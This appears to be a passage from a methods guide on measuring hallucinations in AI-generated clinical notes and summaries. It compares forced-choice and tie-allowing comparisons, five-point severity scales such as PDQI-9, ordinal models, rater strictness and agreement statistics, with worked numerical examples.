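*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how overall preference can differ from judgments of safety. The team retrained a small language model in three ways to respond to people seeking help with their mental health, then had GPT-5, playing 50 patients, compare the original and retrained models. The original won only 1.1% of its comparisons on overall preference but 46.8% on safety. Someone who saw only the overall preferences would probably conclude that the original was far more dangerous than the others, although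 GPT-5 judged it almost as safe.

The researchers then showed six licensed clinicians 100 questions, each with responses from the original model and the best retrained model side by side in random positions. The clinicians compared the responses on seven criteria, including safety and overall preference, and could choose "Both equally good/bad". For 64 of the 100 questions, most clinicians preferred the retrained model overall. Agreement beyond chance was low on safety (0.18) and almost absent on overall preference (0.05), perhaps because each clinician weighed the other criteria differently. Safety in this study included problems such as missing a crisis, so a response with no hallucinations could still be judged less safe.

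Asking a narrower question helps, but raters may still take other qualities into account. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from three general-purpose models with those from OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, using 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in June 2026. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 physicians saw two answers to a question in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them. They answered five questions about each pair, including "Which response is more factually accurate?", and could choose "much better" or "somewhat better" for either answer, or "about equal".

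The main result is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. The table shows it for accuracy. The first two columns cover physicians who saw only the text of the answers, and the last two also include those who saw citations.

| | All wins and losses | Counting only "much better" | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
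| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +9.6 | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | +2.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +0.2 | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −12.6 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. The researchers didn't control length, so the longer answers may have been more accurate. But a longer answer has more room for mistakes, and physicians probably gave some credit for thoroughness even though they were supposed to judge only accuracy. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, so that credit could explain a good part of its poor result.

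OpenEvidence still came first among both long and short answers, and among physicians who didn't have an account with it. The company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers worked for it and they analysed the data without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 completed the survey. OpenEvidence's users may also ask it the kinds of questions it answers well, but it still led on questions from a separate benchmark, by a smaller margin (14.1 points on accuracy).

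### Should raters be allowed to call a tie?

Thurstone wrote his law for experiments in which observers can't answer "equal". The main argument for excluding that answer is that people who think two texts are equally bad often lean slightly one way, and these leanings add up over many raters. Someone who can answer "equal" may also stop looking when the comparison gets difficult. If two notes each contain a wrong dose, a rater who has to choose may go back and work out which dose is more dangerous.

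Slight leanings can add more noise than information. In the earlier example, B is worse by 0.5σ. If raters call a tie whenever their two impressions differ by less than σ, then out of 100 raters, about 36 pick B, 14 pick A and 50 call a tie. If those 50 had to choose, they would split about 28 to 22 in favour of B. A study that forced a choice would need between a fifth and a quarter more comparisons than one that allowed ties to detect the difference between A and B with the same confidence.

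Allowing ties makes a study less efficient if raters overuse them. If raters call a tie unless their impressions of the two texts differ by more than 3σ, 95% of answers are ties, and the study needs over three times as many comparisons as one that forbids ties. Forbidding ties is therefore mainly useful when raters would otherwise avoid making decisions. It does not make careful raters' answers more informative unless having to choose makes them read more closely.

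Hallucinations raise a more serious problem for forced choice, because often neither text has any. In the study by Small and colleagues, physicians found no difference in made-up content in most comparisons. If they had been forced to choose, many of those answers would have depended on chance or on something else, such as writing style.

Suppose raters compare 90 pairs of notes from scribes X and Y, and 60 of the pairs contain no hallucinations. In the other 30, X has the worse hallucination 24 times, or 80%. If raters guess at random on the 60 clean pairs, X still comes out as worse, but in only about 54 of the 90 pairs, or 60%. If they instead judge the clean pairs by style, and Y's writing is clumsier, they might pick Y in 42 of them. X's total is then 18 + 24 = 42 out of 90, so Y wrongly appears to have the worse hallucinations, and adding raters would only increase confidence in that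 result.

Removing the clean pairs would solve this, but someone has to find them first. A tie option lets raters identify them while rating. Kocaman and colleagues gave their physician raters four options: one model, the other model, "neutral" and "none", meaning that neither answer met the required standard. They argued that without "none", evaluators might feel pressure to pick the "least bad" answer. On factuality in clinical summaries, the physicians preferred the smaller John Snow Labs model 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25%, and rated the two equal 22%. The other 6% were presumably "none".

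Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1970 to handle ties. If items i and j have scores αi and αj, the probabilities of a win by i, a win by j and a tie are proportional to αi, αj and δ√(αiαj), so a larger δ means more ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal, with probability δ/(2 + δ), and that each tie counts as half a win for each item in estimating the scores.

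For the CLEVER summaries, leaving out the 6%, the model gives the John Snow Labs system a score 1.88 times GPT-4o's (47/25). The value of δ is 22/√(47 × 25), or about 0.64, so two equally factual systems would tie about 24% of the time. The same result can sound very different depending on whether someone reports that the John Snow Labs system won 88% more often than GPT-4o, led by 22 percentage points, or won less than half of the comparisons.

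The method of handling ties may not affect the ranking much. Cattelan analysed the choices of 303 students in Vienna between six universities, first by splitting the ties equally and then with a model that estimates how readily people call a tie (δ). London's score was 0.98 by the first method and 1.00 by the second, and the order of the universities was the same. But ties made up at most 22% of the answers for any pair, and they can be far more common with hallucinations. Using a single δ for every pair is also unrealistic when some pairs contain no errors, because careful raters should nearly always call those a tie but may rarely do so when each note contains a different error.

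### Recording how much worse

The physicians in the OpenEvidence study gave graded preferences, choosing one of five answers to each question. In the models that Cattelan reviews, the rater's impression of the difference falls on a continuous line, and thresholds divide the line into the five answers. Researchers estimate the thresholds from the data, so they don't have to assume that the step from "about equal" to "somewhat better" is as large as the step from "somewhat better" to "much better". But raters can have different thresholds, so one person's "much better" may be another's "somewhat better". Graded preferences therefore bring back some of the differences in scale use that a simple choice avoids.

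The grades show that most of OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy came from mild preferences, which a forced choice would have hidden. The lead fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win. Gemini and Claude were nearly level on accuracy, with Gemini winning 28.5% of their comparisons and Claude 26.4%. A forced choice might also have shown that the two were evenly matched, but not that physicians found their answers about equally accurate 45% of the time.

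*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen et al., preprint 2023, *Nature Medicine* 2024) reports an older study in which ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by medical experts. Five radiologists judged 100 pairs based on radiology reports, and five hospital physicians judged 100 pairs based on patients' questions and 100 based on progress notes. The researchers left out summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the task closest to writing a visit note, because the texts were too long to compare comfortably.

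The physicians judged correctness by comparing the amount of false information on a five-point scale with equivalence in the middle, so they gave a graded preference rather than a forced choice. They also compared the summaries for completeness and conciseness. Across all three questions combined, the model's summaries were better in 36% of cases, equivalent in 45% and worse in 19%. These are the study's best-known figures, but they don't show how often the model's summary contained less false information. On correctness alone, GPT-4 did significantly better overall and on two of the three tasks. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a scoping review, disputes the broader claim that the model outperformed experts, citing the study's design and evaluation method.

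Van Veen and colleagues also counted fabricated information separately. They found invented facts in 5% of the model's summaries and 12% of the experts', distorted facts in 2% and 4%, and misread ambiguities in 6% and 9%. These rates add up to 38%, so at least 62% of the pairs contained none of these errors. A forced choice would have made the physicians pick one summary as more correct in those pairs too.

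### A winner can still be dangerous

Forced choices can't show how severe any hallucination is in absolute terms. Adding the same amount to every text's μ, or multiplying every α by ten, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical preferences when one likes everything and the other dislikes everything. If someone added the same fatal dosing error to every note in a study, raters might make much the same choices as before.

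For the same reason, a hospital can't work out from OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on accuracy how often the tool's answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Vishwanath and colleagues, whose reviewers scored each answer on its own on a four-point scale and rated general-purpose models above specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. The two studies used different questions and different kinds of raters, so the contrast doesn't show that the rating method changed the ranking.

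Asking about harm after the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. Van Veen and colleagues took pairs of summaries that physicians had found to differ in completeness or correctness and asked how much harm the worse summary could do compared with the better one. They reported possible harm from 22% of the experts' summaries and 16% of the model's. But they assumed that pairs without a clear difference contributed no harm, so a pair in which both summaries left out the same cancer diagnosis would have counted as harmless.

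A tie option such as "Both equally good/bad" can hide that both answers fail. The separate "none" option in CLEVER is better because it lets raters record this, provided they are clear about the minimum standard.

Another weakness of scores for whole systems is that every choice counts the same. Suppose Scribe X adds one harmless detail to each of 60 notes, while Scribe Y makes no mistakes in 59 notes but invents a prescription for a blood thinner in the last. Raters who pick the worse note in each pair will choose X 59 times and Y once, and the Bradley–Terry model will give X a score 59 times as bad, even though most hospitals would rather have X. Graded preferences help only a little. If "somewhat worse" counts as one point and "much worse" as two, X still has 59 points against it and Y has two.

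To find out whether a text is acceptable, and not just whether it is better than another, researchers can ask a second question about each text, such as whether it would be safe to sign. They can also include in some pairs a reference note that clinicians have already agreed is barely acceptable. Texts that raters usually judge worse than the reference are then probably unacceptable. A shared reference would also let researchers combine results from different hospitals, which they can't do with choices alone unless the studies share at least one text or system.

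## Five-point scales: rating each text on its own

A hospital that wants to know whether a scribe's notes are safe needs each note rated on its own, regardless of what competing software would have written. A five-point scale can do this, but the meaning of a 4 depends almost entirely on how the researchers described that grade.

### Building a severity scale

The easiest mistake to make with a five-point scale is getting its direction wrong. A high score is bad on a severity scale but good on most note-quality scales, so "4 out of 5" can describe a dangerous note or a good one. Researchers also need to describe each category, choose examples and train the raters.

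The scale below is an untested illustration. Raters score the worst hallucination in the note and assume that nobody notices the error before acting on it.

| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No hallucination, or none that could affect care | The patient found parking easily |
| 2 | Could confuse staff or waste their time, but not change tests or treatment | An invented phone call from a pharmacy |
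| 3 | Could lead to an unnecessary test, a short delay or mild, passing harm | An invented cough that leads to a chest X-ray |
| 4 | Could lead to the wrong treatment and serious but temporary harm | A blood pressure drug that the patient doesn't take |
| 5 | Could lead to death or permanent injury | Ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner |

Note A gets a 4 because an infection may get worse without the best antibiotic. Note B gets a 1, and adding ten more remarks about parking would not change that. Without the second rule, a rater might give Note A a 2, reasoning that the patient would probably correct the mistake.

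Some raters would still give Note A a 3, since another antibiotic usually works. Adding a false allergy to the examples would end the disagreement, but raters would then be looking up the answer for Note A instead of judging it. Examples are most useful when they fall near the boundary between two categories and don't appear in the study's notes.

Many published scales have words only at the ends. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that sharpens images, used a scale from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe hallucination). Note B contains three hallucinations, so it couldn't get a 1 on this scale, and a rater who took "severe" to refer to amount might even give it a 4. When the researchers gave a language model a similar task, they asked it for the "amount" of hallucination.

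*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes each point on its scale in words. Raters use the instrument, PDSQI-9, to score language models' summaries of patient records, and higher scores are better. For accuracy, a summary gets a 5 if the rater can trace every statement to the notes. It gets a 4 if a statement has the wrong source or timing but is right about diagnosis and treatment, and a 3 if a statement comes from the notes but appears in the wrong context. A summary with one major error involving an obvious falsification or fabrication gets a 2, and a summary with several gets a 1.

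Note A would probably get a 2 on this scale. Note B is harder to rate, because an invented remark about parking is a fabrication but hardly a major error. A 4 seems the closest fit. The instructions do make clear that a summary has not fabricated anything if it repeats a mistake from the doctor's note.

The researchers also trained their seven physician raters. Three senior physicians first scored three example cases, which they then used in a live training session. The raters had practice days to ask questions and raise disagreements, and each scored three more cases alone. They started on the full set only after the team had confirmed that the raters agreed.

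Pairs of examples can show raters what should change a score. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives such examples to a language model that scores medical advice from 1 to 5, but human raters could use them too. Under the heading for high-risk drugs, "you might ask your doctor about adjusting your warfarin" scores 3, while an instruction to stop such a drug without a physician's supervision scores 5. Both statements could be about the same drug, so raters can see that the score depends on whether a doctor stays involved.

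### PDQI-9 and the hallucination items added to it

Clinical researchers often start from the older Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Raters score a note from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely") on each of nine items: how up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent it is.

PDQI-9 describes only the ideal note for each item. An accurate note, for example, "is true" and "free of incorrect information". Note A, with its one false allergy, falls short of that, but the description doesn't help a rater choose between a 4 and a 2. A study of notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, dropped the "useful" item because the researchers found "extremely relevant" too ambiguous to score.

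In *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (2012), Stetson, Bakken and colleagues validated the instrument on three sets each of admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Seven directors or assistant directors of training programmes and 24 other senior physicians scored the notes. The researchers compared the total scores with a single overall rating and checked that the instrument separated the best notes from the worst. They called for trials at other hospitals, in other specialties and on other clinicians' notes. Their results support using PDQI-9 to judge the general quality of physicians' notes, but don't show that it can measure hallucinations, which was not one of the nine items.

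Later studies have modified the PDQI-9 in different ways, so their total scores are not comparable. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* used eight items and rewrote "synthesised" to ask whether the note reflected the clinician's own understanding of the patient. Palm and colleagues scored 11 criteria and added a yes-or-no question about hallucinations. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* (Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues, 2026), a study in a Swiss hospital, used ten items, including "Free from Hallucination", with language models as the raters. It gave notes from one of the four workflows an automatic 5 for that item and judged notes from the other three against them.

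A total score can also hide hallucinations. In the study by Palm and colleagues, the physicians' notes and the scribe's notes had nearly the same average across the scored criteria (4.25 and 4.20), but reviewers reported hallucinations in 20% of the physicians' notes and 31% of the scribe's. The scribe's notes made up much of the lost score by being more thorough and better organised.

In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used a separate five-point item for hallucinations. Two trainee physicians listened to each of 31 phone calls about suspected heart attacks and rated how far GPT-4o's summary was "free from hallucination", from "not at all" to "completely". The average rating was 4.4.

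That average is hard to interpret because the definition covered anything raters couldn't verify in the recording, so they marked summaries down for inferences that were often clinically reasonable. For instance, GPT-4o inferred that a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state had hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver disease), although nobody on the call had named it. Summaries also sometimes recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. This second kind of error could be much more dangerous, and Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring the two separately. Alternatively, raters could score both by possible harm.

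### From perceived severity to a score

A threshold model links these scores to perceived severity. It keeps the typical severity μ and the random error from Thurstone's model, here with σ equal to 1. The rater divides the range of possible impressions at four cut-points, τ1 to τ4. An impression below τ1 gets a 1, one between τ1 and τ2 gets a 2, and so on up to a 5 for anything above τ4. The chance of a score of k or lower is

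P(score ≤ k) = Φ(τk − μ)

Like the thresholds for graded preferences, the cut-points don't have to be evenly spaced.

This example uses the two texts from the forced-choice calculations (not Notes A and B), where text B is more severe by 0.5. Here μA is 0, μB is 0.5 and the cut-points are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Score | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 6.1% |
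| 4 or 5 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Most texts get a 1, the lowest severity score, so the scale can't separate them. This is called a floor effect. If a different rater scores each text, A and B both get a 1 about 58% of the time (0.841 × 0.691). They get the same score above 1 in 3% of cases, B scores higher in 27%, and A scores higher in 12%.

Scores also cluster at the top of scales on which high scores are good. To validate PDSQI-9, researchers deliberately produced some bad summaries, using weaker models and instructions to introduce errors, but the median accuracy score was still 5, the highest possible. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, and accuracy averaged 4.83 for clinicians' notes and 4.67 for the software's. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating clinical documentation software, mentions an emergency medicine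 study in which PDQI-9 did not adequately separate good scribe notes from bad ones.

Some of these ties are correct, because two notes without hallucinations should get the same severity score. Ties are a problem when the lowest category also covers notes that differ in ways the researcher cares about. In the example, moving the first cut-point from 1 to 0 would cut ties at the lowest score from 58% to 15%. A researcher could try to do this by reserving 1 for notes without hallucinations and moving trivial hallucinations up to 2, but would then have to merge two of the higher categories to keep the scale at five points.

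### Why an average can mislead

Ordinal data have a known order and "nothing more", according to *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021), a statistician's blog post. Averaging five-point ratings, however, treats the steps between grades as equal.

Suppose raters use the illustrative scale to score 20 notes from each of two scribes. Scribe X gets a 2 on every note, for an average of 2.0. Scribe Y gets a 1 on 17 notes and a 5 on the other three, for an average of 1.6. Y has the better average, although three of its notes could kill or permanently injure someone. If the five grades instead counted as 0, 1, 5, 25 and 100 points of harm, X would average 1 and Y 15. Both sets of numbers keep the grades in the same order, so the order alone can't show which scribe is worse.

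Averages can also distort the size of a difference. Texts A and B in the threshold example have average scores of 1.18 and 1.38, a gap of 0.20. If the perceived severity of both texts were 2.5 higher, their averages would be 3.00 and 3.48. The gap in perceived severity would still be 0.5, but the gap between the averages would more than double, to 0.48, because fewer scores would be at the minimum of 1.

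In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as measurements with equal steps. The researchers showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and inversions, in which the group with the higher underlying mean gets the lower average score. Averaging several ordinal items, as in a PDQI-9 total, doesn't solve the problem.

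Average ratings can put two groups in the wrong order when perceived severity is more spread out in one of them. With the same cut-points, suppose perceived severity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for Scribe X, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for Scribe Y. Y's notes seem less severe on average, yet their average rating is 1.38, against 1.18 for X. Ratings can't go below 1, so very low impressions can't fully offset the unusually high ones that raise Y's average.

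Whether the average score is misleading here depends on why Y's scores are more spread out. If Y's raters were simply less consistent, Y looks worse than it is. But if Y's notes really vary more, about 4% of them score 4 or 5, compared with 0.1% of X's, and a hospital would be right to prefer X.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordinal regression, which fits a threshold model to the scores. It estimates the cut-points and the difference between the systems together. The basic version assumes the same spread for every system, so a researcher who suspects that the spreads differ should estimate them separately. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software.

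Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested how much this choice matters for ratings of generated text. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings, used the results to simulate new studies comparing two systems, and analysed each simulated study as both ordinal and interval data. Both analyses allowed for some raters and texts having higher scores than others, and for some raters favouring one system. The ordinal analysis was always more likely to detect a real difference, and with 50 texts it was about as powerful as the interval analysis with 100. The simulation somewhat favours the ordinal analysis because the data came from an ordinal model. Also, none of the original ratings were clinical. Still, halving the number of texts would save a lot of time when a physician needs ten minutes for each one.

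Researchers can avoid most of these problems without a model by reporting how many notes received each score. They can also report the share of notes at or above a harm threshold. In the example with 20 notes from each scribe, 0% of Scribe X's notes and 15% of Scribe Y's scored 4 or more. These percentages don't depend on the spacing of the grades, but they treat a 4 and a 5 as the same unless researchers also report the share that scored 5.

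People have argued for decades about whether averaging ordinal scores is acceptable, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Averages are easy to understand, and in large samples they usually lead to the same conclusion as an ordinal model, provided the two sets of scores have a similar shape and spread and few scores are at the ends of the scale. Howcroft and Rieser accept that simpler methods may be enough when differences are large.

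The average also reliably shows which of two scribes is worse if one has the larger share of notes at 2 or above, at 3 or above, at 4 or above and at 5. That scribe will have the worse average whatever numbers a researcher assigns to the grades, as long as the numbers keep the grades in order. Averaging is also right if the numbers stand for real quantities, such as the expected cost of each type of error. Severity scores for clinical notes often don't meet these conditions, because most notes get the lowest score and the few dangerous ones matter most.

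### Strict raters and changing standards

A rater's general harshness cancels out in a forced choice, but not when different people score different notes. If a rater perceives every text as more severe by h, the chance of a score of k or lower becomes Φ(τk − μ − h). When h is 0.5, this rater gives text A a score of 1 only 69% of the time, exactly as often as an average rater gives that score to the more severe text B, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the rater is harsh or the text is worse.

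Palm and colleagues found that one of their cardiology reviewers was a "hard grader" who consistently gave lower scores than the others. The same two reviewers scored both notes for each visit, so the low scores didn't favor either kind of note, but they would make it unfair to compare cardiology notes with those from other specialties. Wrenn and colleagues singled out five summaries on which the two raters disagreed most. The same rater had scored all five and gave the lower average on four.

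Statistical models can correct for strictness if the raters' work overlaps, for example because each rater scores notes from every system. A common choice is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to five-point ratings of summaries, on which high scores are good:

log[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τc

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the strictness of the rater and δ the difficulty of scoring well on that criterion. The τc are again thresholds, but between neighbouring scores. Each extra unit of strictness reduces a rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores to about 37% of their previous value.

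Researchers can also use the order of the thresholds to check whether the response categories work as intended, as in *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of hate speech ratings. If the threshold between 3 and 4 is lower than the one between 2 and 3, then 3 is not the most likely score at any level of quality. The description of that category may need rewriting, or raters may not need the category at all.

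Besides strictness, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) discuss centrality, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. A rater with this habit might give Note A a 3 and Note B a 2, while a colleague gives them a 4 and a 1. The two raters agree about which note is worse and have the same average, so adjusting for strictness would change nothing. But Note A would reach a threshold of 4 only under the colleague's scores.

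A rater's standards can also change during a session. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring strictness for this reason, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common models assume strictness stays constant, although a score may depend on what the rater has just read. If a physician scores all of Scribe X's notes in the morning and all of Scribe Y's in the afternoon, and becomes more lenient over the day, Y will look safer. Repeating a few reference notes during the session can reveal such changes, provided the rater doesn't recognise them.

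Some researchers have tried a ten-point scale to let raters make finer distinctions. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), the ten-point scale improved reliability on two sets of news summaries, though not to a high level on every measure. More points can reduce a floor effect if raters use the extra ones for mild errors. But if a 1 still means "no hallucination or a trivial one", just as many notes will get a 1. Ten categories are also harder to describe, and few clinicians could explain how a 6 for harm differs from a 7. Describing five categories well is probably a better use of researchers' time.

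### Comparing notes with a safety requirement

The main advantage of rating each text on its own is that the scores can show an absolute level. A pair of scores can show that "both are bad" (*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, 2026), which a forced choice cannot.

A hospital can therefore set a requirement before it sees any results, for example that fewer than 1% of notes may contain a hallucination that scores 4 or 5. Testing this takes hundreds of notes. If raters check 299 randomly chosen notes and find no hallucinations that score 4 or 5, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If they check only 50 and find none, the rate could still be almost 6%.

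These calculations assume that the scores are right. In the threshold model, a note whose typical severity is one unit below the cut-point for a 4 will still get a 4 or 5 from 16% of raters. If many notes are just below the cut-point, these mistakes could make a safe scribe fail. A second rater can review every note scored 4 or 5, but this won't catch notes that the first rater scored too low. For example, someone who overlooks the false allergy will give Note A a 1. Hospitals should have a second rater check a random sample of the low scores too.

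Everyone who applies the requirement also has to interpret it the same way. If one hospital's raters give a false allergy a 3 and another's give it a 4, the same software could pass at the first hospital and fail at the second. Having both hospitals score the same reference notes would show whether they use the scale the same way.

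## How far raters agree under each method, and what each costs

Two hospitals can share a severity scale only if their raters would give the same note the same grade. Researchers test this by having several people rate the same texts and calculating an agreement statistic. There are many such statistics, and the same ratings can show high agreement on one and low agreement on another.

### Agreement on scores

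Suppose two physicians grade the worst hallucination in each of four notes.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second physician | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

They give the same grade to two notes out of four, which is 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for luck. If each physician had handed out the same grades in a random order, they would have matched on 25% of the notes on average. Kappa is the improvement on chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

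κ = (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as just as bad as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger differences more, usually by squaring them. The average squared difference between the physicians' grades is 0.5, and it would be 4 if the grades were paired at random, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. Weighted kappa suits a severity scale better than plain kappa, although squaring the differences treats the steps between grades as equal.

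Krippendorff's alpha also compares actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it estimates chance from all the raters' pooled scores. With squared differences, alpha for the four notes is 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if some skipped some notes, and researchers can choose a distance measure that suits ordinal grades.

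A fourth statistic, r_WG, doesn't depend on how much the notes differ from each other. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, gives the formula as

r_WG = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of the scores for one text. The usual choice for σ² is the variance if raters picked every grade equally often, which is (A² − 1)/12 for A grades, or 2 for a five-point scale. Note 4's scores of 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.5, so its r_WG is 0.75. Each note gets its own value, which helps researchers find the notes that divide raters.

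O'Neill warns that equal use of all the grades may be a poor model of random rating. Scores on quality scales tend to cluster at the top, and two raters who each chose 4 or 5 by coin toss for every note would have an average r_WG of 0.875.

### When almost every note gets the same grade

The floor effect makes kappa hard to interpret. Suppose two physicians grade 100 notes. Each gives 96 notes a 1 and the other four a 2, but no note gets a 2 from both. They agree on 92% of the notes, and r_WG averages 0.98. But they would agree on 92.3% by chance (0.96² + 0.04²), so kappa is −0.04. If each had given a 2 to half of the notes and they still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84.

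*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example in which two examiners looked at 60 eyes and judged whether each animal was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, and both said yes for 52 of those. Kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers changed the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 yes and 26 no, kappa rose to 0.77.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but in the example with 100 notes, the low kappa reflects real disagreement. The physicians never flagged the same note, so each would give a hospital a completely different list of faulty notes. However, kappa depends heavily on the few notes they flagged. If the physicians had agreed on two of their four, kappa would have been 0.48. Researchers can make this clear by also reporting how often one physician flagged a note that the other had flagged, which is 0%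 in the original example and 50% in this version.

A near-zero kappa can also come from careless raters. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that one category may dominate because it is actually common or because a rater tends to choose it. Kappa alone doesn't show whether the notes were clean or a physician gave everything a 1 without checking. Planting a few known errors in the notes would help tell these cases apart.

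Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, had medically trained annotators at the US National Library of Medicine rate how relevant questions and answers drawn from textbooks were to general practice. The annotators gave almost every item a 5. Pairs of annotators disagreed on only 72 of 2,501 items, yet Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, averaged 0.015. The paper also reports an average weighted kappa of 0.94 for the same ratings, which is hard to reconcile with so few scores below 5.

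### Agreement on rankings

Choices and rankings need other statistics. Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of texts. If two physicians rank four notes from worst to best and differ only in the order of the middle two, they agree on five of the six pairs. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means two people put 75% of pairs in the same order.

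Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more raters. Suppose three physicians rank three notes, and two of them choose the order 1, 2, 3 while the third swaps the last two. The notes' ranks add up to 3, 7 and 8. The squared distances of these totals from their average of 6 add up to 14. Perfect agreement would give totals of 3, 6 and 9 and a sum of 18, so W is 14/18, or 0.78. W isn't corrected for chance, so five people who ranked texts at random would still get a W of 0.2 on average.

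Split-half reliability measures whether a repeat of the study would give the same results for whole systems. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) divide the judgments into two groups that share neither raters nor documents. They average each system's scores within each group, correlate the two sets of averages, and repeat this with 1,000 random divisions. For example, if three scribes average 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4 for severity in one half and 1.3, 1.5 and 2.2 in the other, the correlation is 0.99.

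Split-half reliability can be high even when raters agree poorly on individual texts, because their errors cancel out in the averages. It's the relevant measure for a hospital choosing between two scribes, while agreement on single notes is more relevant to deciding whether a particular note is safe.

### Ratings against choices for news summaries

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* offers the most direct comparison for hallucinations. It used 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DM and XSum. Four systems from 2019 and 2020 summarised each article. Online workers either rated how well each summary matched its article or used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least accurate of the four summaries. Three workers judged each block of five articles.

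The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers recorded, on a three-point scale, how far apart the best and worst summaries were.

| | Five-point rating | Ten-point rating | Best-worst | Best-worst with size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, alpha | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| CNN/DM, split-half | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| XSum, alpha | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
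| XSum, split-half | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling was much more reliable than five-point ratings on CNN/DM, but about equally reliable on XSum. The systems' average ratings were much closer together on CNN/DM (3.86 to 4.02) than on XSum (2.79 to 3.43), and workers gave most CNN/DM summaries a 4 or 5. Workers used the five-point scale more similarly to one another on XSum, probably because they saw some clearly bad summaries there.

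A simple model shows why the differences between texts matter. Suppose the variance in scores is the sum of V from real differences between texts, H from differences in how harsh raters are, and E from random error. The texts then account for V/(V + H + E) of the variance in ratings. When a rater compares two texts, their harshness cancels out, so the share for comparisons is V/(V + E).

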